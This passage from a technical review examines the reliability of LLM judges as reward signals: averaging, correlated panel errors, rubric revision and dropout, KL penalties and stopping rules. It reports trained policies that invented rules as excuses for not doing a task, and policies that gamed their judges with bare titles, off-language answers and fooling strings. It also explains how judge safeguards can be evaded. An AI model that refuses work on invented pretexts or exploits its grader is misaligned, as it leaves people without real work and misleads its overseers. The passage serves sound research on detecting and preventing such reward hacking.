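where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on one run. Only the second term shrinks as *m* grows. Take a noise of 0.6 points, roughly what *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured on a ten-point scale, and a bias of 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.61 for one score, 0.34 for an average of four and 0.27 for an average of sixteen. It can never fall below 0.25.

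Averaging repeated scores can make a wrong choice more likely. Suppose best-of-2 compares an answer of quality 6 with an answer of quality 5.8 that the judge overrates by 0.5. The worse answer wins 64% of the time with one score each, 92% of the time with sixteen scores each, and every time with a deterministic judge. So repeated scoring is worth doing when the noise is large compared with the bias.

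### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel uses several different judges instead of several runs of one. If the errors of *k* judges each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ) ÷ *k*

Uncorrelated errors cancel as noise does. If ρ is 1, the panel is no better than one judge. In between, the variance approaches ρ × σ² and goes no lower, however many judges join. Dividing σ² by the panel's variance gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

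effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models answered questions about what short texts imply, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common label among the 100 people who had labelled that item. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges.

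| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Changing the prompt's wording or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18, so the shared errors have little to do with sampling. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. People disagree about many of the inference items, so a shared "error" there may be a reasonable reading. But the figure was similar on RewardBench, at 1.99 votes, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed.

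A panel can still be worth having, because a developer can use one without the correct labels needed to identify the best single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, estimated only 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, yet its panel outperformed every member. Errors in that study had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found that family made much less difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers.

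These figures describe a fixed set of items, but an optimiser changes the items. When a panel of nine judges averages its scores, an error made by one judge adds a ninth as much undeserved credit as the same error made by all nine. Optimising against the average should therefore increasingly produce outputs that exploit errors the judges share. Gupta and Joshi report that neither of the two aggregation studies in their survey tested its method in reinforcement learning, so the size of this effect is unknown.

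A stricter rule is to give credit only when every judge does, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their reference scores. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of bad outputs. Both would accept the same bad output 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 4.5% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.39. If each judge also rejects 10% of good outputs, with the same correlation, the rule rejects 15.5% of them. The rule therefore reduces false positives but adds equally to false negatives, which leaves the sum of the two error rates, and so *J*, unchanged. This is usually a good trade in training, because systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning in the planted-fault experiments, while false positives could ruin it.

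Researchers tried the same idea on trained reward models before LLM panels became common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising a conservative combination of several reward models was highly effective against over-optimisation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources needed by attaching several small scoring layers to one shared network, and used the lowest score instead of the mean. Using the lowest score prevents an inflated reward when only some of the models overrate an output, but not when they all do, and sharing a network may make them all overrate the same output more often.

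### Rewriting the judge's instructions during training

If the judge never changes, any loophole in it stays open throughout training, so another approach is to keep revising the judge. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which adds a second language model to supervise the judge. Every few batches, this supervisor receives a sample of tasks with the policy's responses, their scores and the current rubric. It checks for scoring mistakes and loopholes, proposes a revised rubric for each sampled response, and merges the proposals into a single rubric, which the judge uses until the next revision.

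In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to write argumentative essays while the supervisor revised the rubric 40 times. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' essays in pairs. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Rubric used in training | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
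|---|---|---|
| Revised by MPO | 1168 | 1244 |
| Written by experts, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Simple starting rubric, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Optimised automatically beforehand, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

With the larger judge, MPO's lead over the best fixed rubric corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The experts' rubric failed with that judge because the policy learned to write only a title, which often earned 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeats also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they add little evidence.

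MPO did not prevent such tricks. Its policies also sometimes wrote bare titles or answered in Chinese until a revision closed the loophole. Such revisions only work if the supervisor detects the problem, and in some runs the supervisor was the same model as the judge. Gains were smaller where the task left less to interpret. On a maths benchmark, MPO reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 49.3% for the best fixed rubric. On summaries, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the automatically optimised rubric, but GPT-4o had helped to write that rubric and may have favoured its results.

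However, revising the rubric means that scores from different stages are no longer comparable. MPO's rubrics gained criteria and available points, so the reward rose partly because the scale grew. When Kim and colleagues scored the same 1,000 essays with different versions of the rubric and adjusted for the available points, the later versions tended to give lower marks. A rising reward may therefore reflect a better policy or a longer scale, and the policy may improve even when the reward stays flat. As with a change of judge version, this matters less for GRPO than for a prompt optimiser such as GEPA, which would have to rescore its whole pool after each revision. Scoring a fixed set of outputs with every version of the rubric would at least show how far the scale has moved.

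A later variant, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, trains the model that writes the criteria, rewarding it when they lead a small frozen judge to rank a pair of responses correctly. The pairs come entirely from the policy's own outputs, so the criteria can adapt as the policy changes, but a mistake in how the system orders those pairs would carry over into the criteria.

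Developers can also repair the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe fine-tuning an LLM judge on short strings known to fool it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Does deliberate randomness protect the judge?

Drawing a judge at random for each GRPO group, to guard against a stable loophole, gives the same expected score as averaging the whole panel. Before normalisation, the expected update is therefore also the same, and the random draw only adds noise.

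GRPO's normalisation makes a difference. Suppose one judge scores four outputs correctly, and another gives the worst of them six extra points.

| Output | True quality | Advantage if the two judges' scores are averaged | Average advantage if one judge is drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, overrated by one judge | 1 | +0.90 | +0.13 |
| B | 2 | −1.51 | −0.76 |
| C | 3 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| D | 4 | +0.90 | +0.67 |

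Averaging the scores rewards the worst output as much as the best. Random drawing nearly removes that reward, because normalisation stops the biased judge's six points from outweighing the other judge's smaller differences. But a developer could get the same advantages without randomness by running both judges, normalising each judge's scores separately and averaging them. The risk is that a judge that barely distinguishes the outputs would then count as much as one that scores them far apart.

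*Rubric Dropout* directly tested randomness in the criteria by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step and using the remaining criteria as the reward. All 16 outputs in a group were scored on the same criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. The full rubric is a suitable control because its score equals the average over all the random subsets, apart from a scale factor. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. These are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

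| Criteria removed at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in training, using a random subset of the rubric's criteria did better than using the full rubric by one to seven points, but scores still declined. On the science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. On the medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

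The paper's explanation, which it presents as an intuition, is that a shortcut no longer earns reward reliably when the criterion it satisfies is often missing. Some of the gain may come from normalising each random subset separately, as in the example with two judges. Each condition had only one run, and the experiment randomised criteria, not judges.

Removing criteria at random works less well when the criteria overlap. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together further raised the scores given by the stronger judge, for every model size and in both subjects.

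A repeatable judge can still use this kind of randomness. The program used the question's identifier and the step number to choose each subset of criteria, so the reward changed from step to step, but anyone who reran a step would get the same criteria.

### Stopping before the score becomes misleading

With a KL penalty, the policy maximises

average score − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps it closer. The penalty helps if the judge is accurate near the starting point and its errors grow with distance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely when the scores have heavy tails, meaning that extreme scores are far more common than under a normal distribution. A policy can then reach any average score at almost no divergence without being better than the starting model.

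A policy can raise its average score with only a small KL penalty by producing extremely overrated outputs very rarely. Suppose that, because of the judge's errors, the starting model's scores exceed *t* with probability 1 ÷ *t*². If a new policy produces outputs that score above 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 20 points at a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead produces outputs that score above one million with probability 0.001%, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00015.

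Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty on divergence lets true quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none that would raise a policy's average score much without a large divergence. Using the best string for 1% of outputs would have raised the average by less than 0.03 points at a divergence of 13.35. However, real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the theorem may not apply.

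Most LLM judges are safe from this extreme case because their scales have a maximum score. But ordinary exploitation doesn't require extreme scores. The policies that produced made-up rules as excuses for not doing a task, for example, were optimising for a maximum score of 9.

Prompt optimisers have no direct equivalent of the KL penalty. Developers can limit the number of edits or added examples, but Wahi points out that this does not control how much behaviour changes.

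Early stopping is simpler, but it needs a measure other than the training score. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the medical policy peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for periodic checks but not for every output. A developer who had stopped each medical run at its best checkpoint would have gained almost nothing from removing criteria. The top score among 30 checkpoints tends to be partly luck, so a fresh set of questions should confirm the choice.

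### Evidence from outside the loop

Held-out questions show whether a gain depends on the particular questions used in training, but they can't show whether the gain is real if the same judge marks them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used the same judge, at temperature 0.1, for both training and held-out questions. Scores on the held-out questions rose along with the training scores, which is evidence against memorisation. But both scores would also rise if the policy had learned to get higher marks from the judge without giving better answers, and the paper acknowledges that it had no measurements of the judge's agreement with people or with other judges.

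Small held-out sets are also less informative than they look. On the largest suite in Wahi's field report, one optimisation pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. Wahi nonetheless considers the agreement between the two gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

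Human checks can catch errors that a judge repeats. In Wahi's code-rating suite, one library contained passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. Another program had a memory leak that would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. The code looked tidy in both cases, and running the same judge again would probably have repeated the mistake. Reading the highest-scoring outputs is a good use of limited human time, because optimisation will reinforce them.

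A trusted checker that takes too many resources to run at every step may still be practical at some steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic tasks by alternating between the faulty judge and a perfect one. When they used the perfect judge once every ten steps, faults that had made training plateau only delayed improvement. For the fault that caused collapse, this schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the perfect judge on every second step.

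In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which earned high scores from both judges. Once every output contained the trigger, the faulty judge gave them all the same score, so only the training steps that used the perfect judge still changed the policy. This helps explain why a plateau is easier to repair than a collapse. While the harmful habit is still spreading, the steps that use the faulty judge undo what the policy learns from the perfect one.

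Which outputs the checker sees may matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on their own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Checks that overrule the LLM

Determinism has a clearer advantage in deciding whether to accept a change than in scoring quality. Wahi's prompt optimiser puts each proposed edit through three stages:

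1. A program checks that the edit stays within limits on changes and added examples, doesn't tell the model to read files or run commands, and leaves the prompt and its output format intact.
2. An LLM auditor judges whether the edit expresses a general rule or merely memorises a test case.
3. The system runs the edited prompt on the training cases and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls.

The auditor can reject an edit that passed the program's checks, but can't overturn a rejection by the program.

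Repeatability matters here because the optimiser may revise a rejected edit up to three times. If a noisy check wrongly accepted a bad edit on 20% of attempts, the edit would pass within three attempts 49% of the time. A deterministic check would reject the same edit again each time it was resubmitted.

Over roughly 50 rounds, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the program's checks and the auditor, and the system reversed them only after running them. One had cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. An impossible test case, like the one about the full stop in the previous section, exposed another of the 13. Wahi now plants such canary cases in test suites.

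Mechanical checks catch only what their rules cover. The program looks for known ways of telling a model to open a file, so it would miss an unfamiliar phrasing. The stock-phrase prompt from the previous section could have passed every stage. It might not have broken any of the program's rules, the auditor might have approved it, and the final stage would have recorded a higher pass rate because the same biased judge supplied the score.

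Other programs have similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the reference. A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the intended problem. These checks are trustworthy for the narrow property they test, but a developer still has to ask whether that property is enough.

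### What to measure before, during and after

The protocol below combines these safeguards with several items from Gupta and Joshi's reporting checklist. Its central requirement, which *EvoRS* (2026) also stresses, is to test the judge on outputs the policy produces during optimisation, not only on a fixed set.

| Stage | What to measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Scores from repeated runs on identical outputs | Shows the size of the noise and whether averaging would help |
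| Before | Share of groups in which every output gets the same score | Shows how often the judge gives no learning signal |
| Before | False positives and false negatives against human labels or a trusted checker, with examples of each | Reveals errors that recur and may be exploitable |
| Before | Scores for empty answers, stock phrases, padding and self-praise | Finds cheap tricks before the optimiser does |
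| During | Proxy score and an independent measure on the same new outputs | Shows when the two begin to diverge |
| During | Error rates on the policy's latest outputs, plus their length and most common phrases | Detects a judge that is becoming less accurate and a habit that is spreading |
| During | Scores for a fixed set of old outputs | Separates a change in the judge from a change in the policy |
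| After | Best and final checkpoints, on questions that played no part in choosing them | Corrects for lucky selection and reveals late decline |
| After | Blind human comparison with the starting model, without the training rubric | Tests qualities that the rubric left out |
| After | Results from several training runs | Shows whether the gain exceeds the variation between runs |

If the proxy score rises while the independent measure falls, the developer should stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint and read the outputs whose proxy scores rose most. The independent measure also needs checking, because the policy may have learned to exploit flaws in both judges. The best protection against that is to have people rate a small sample of outputs at each major checkpoint, even if the sample is too small to give a precise score.
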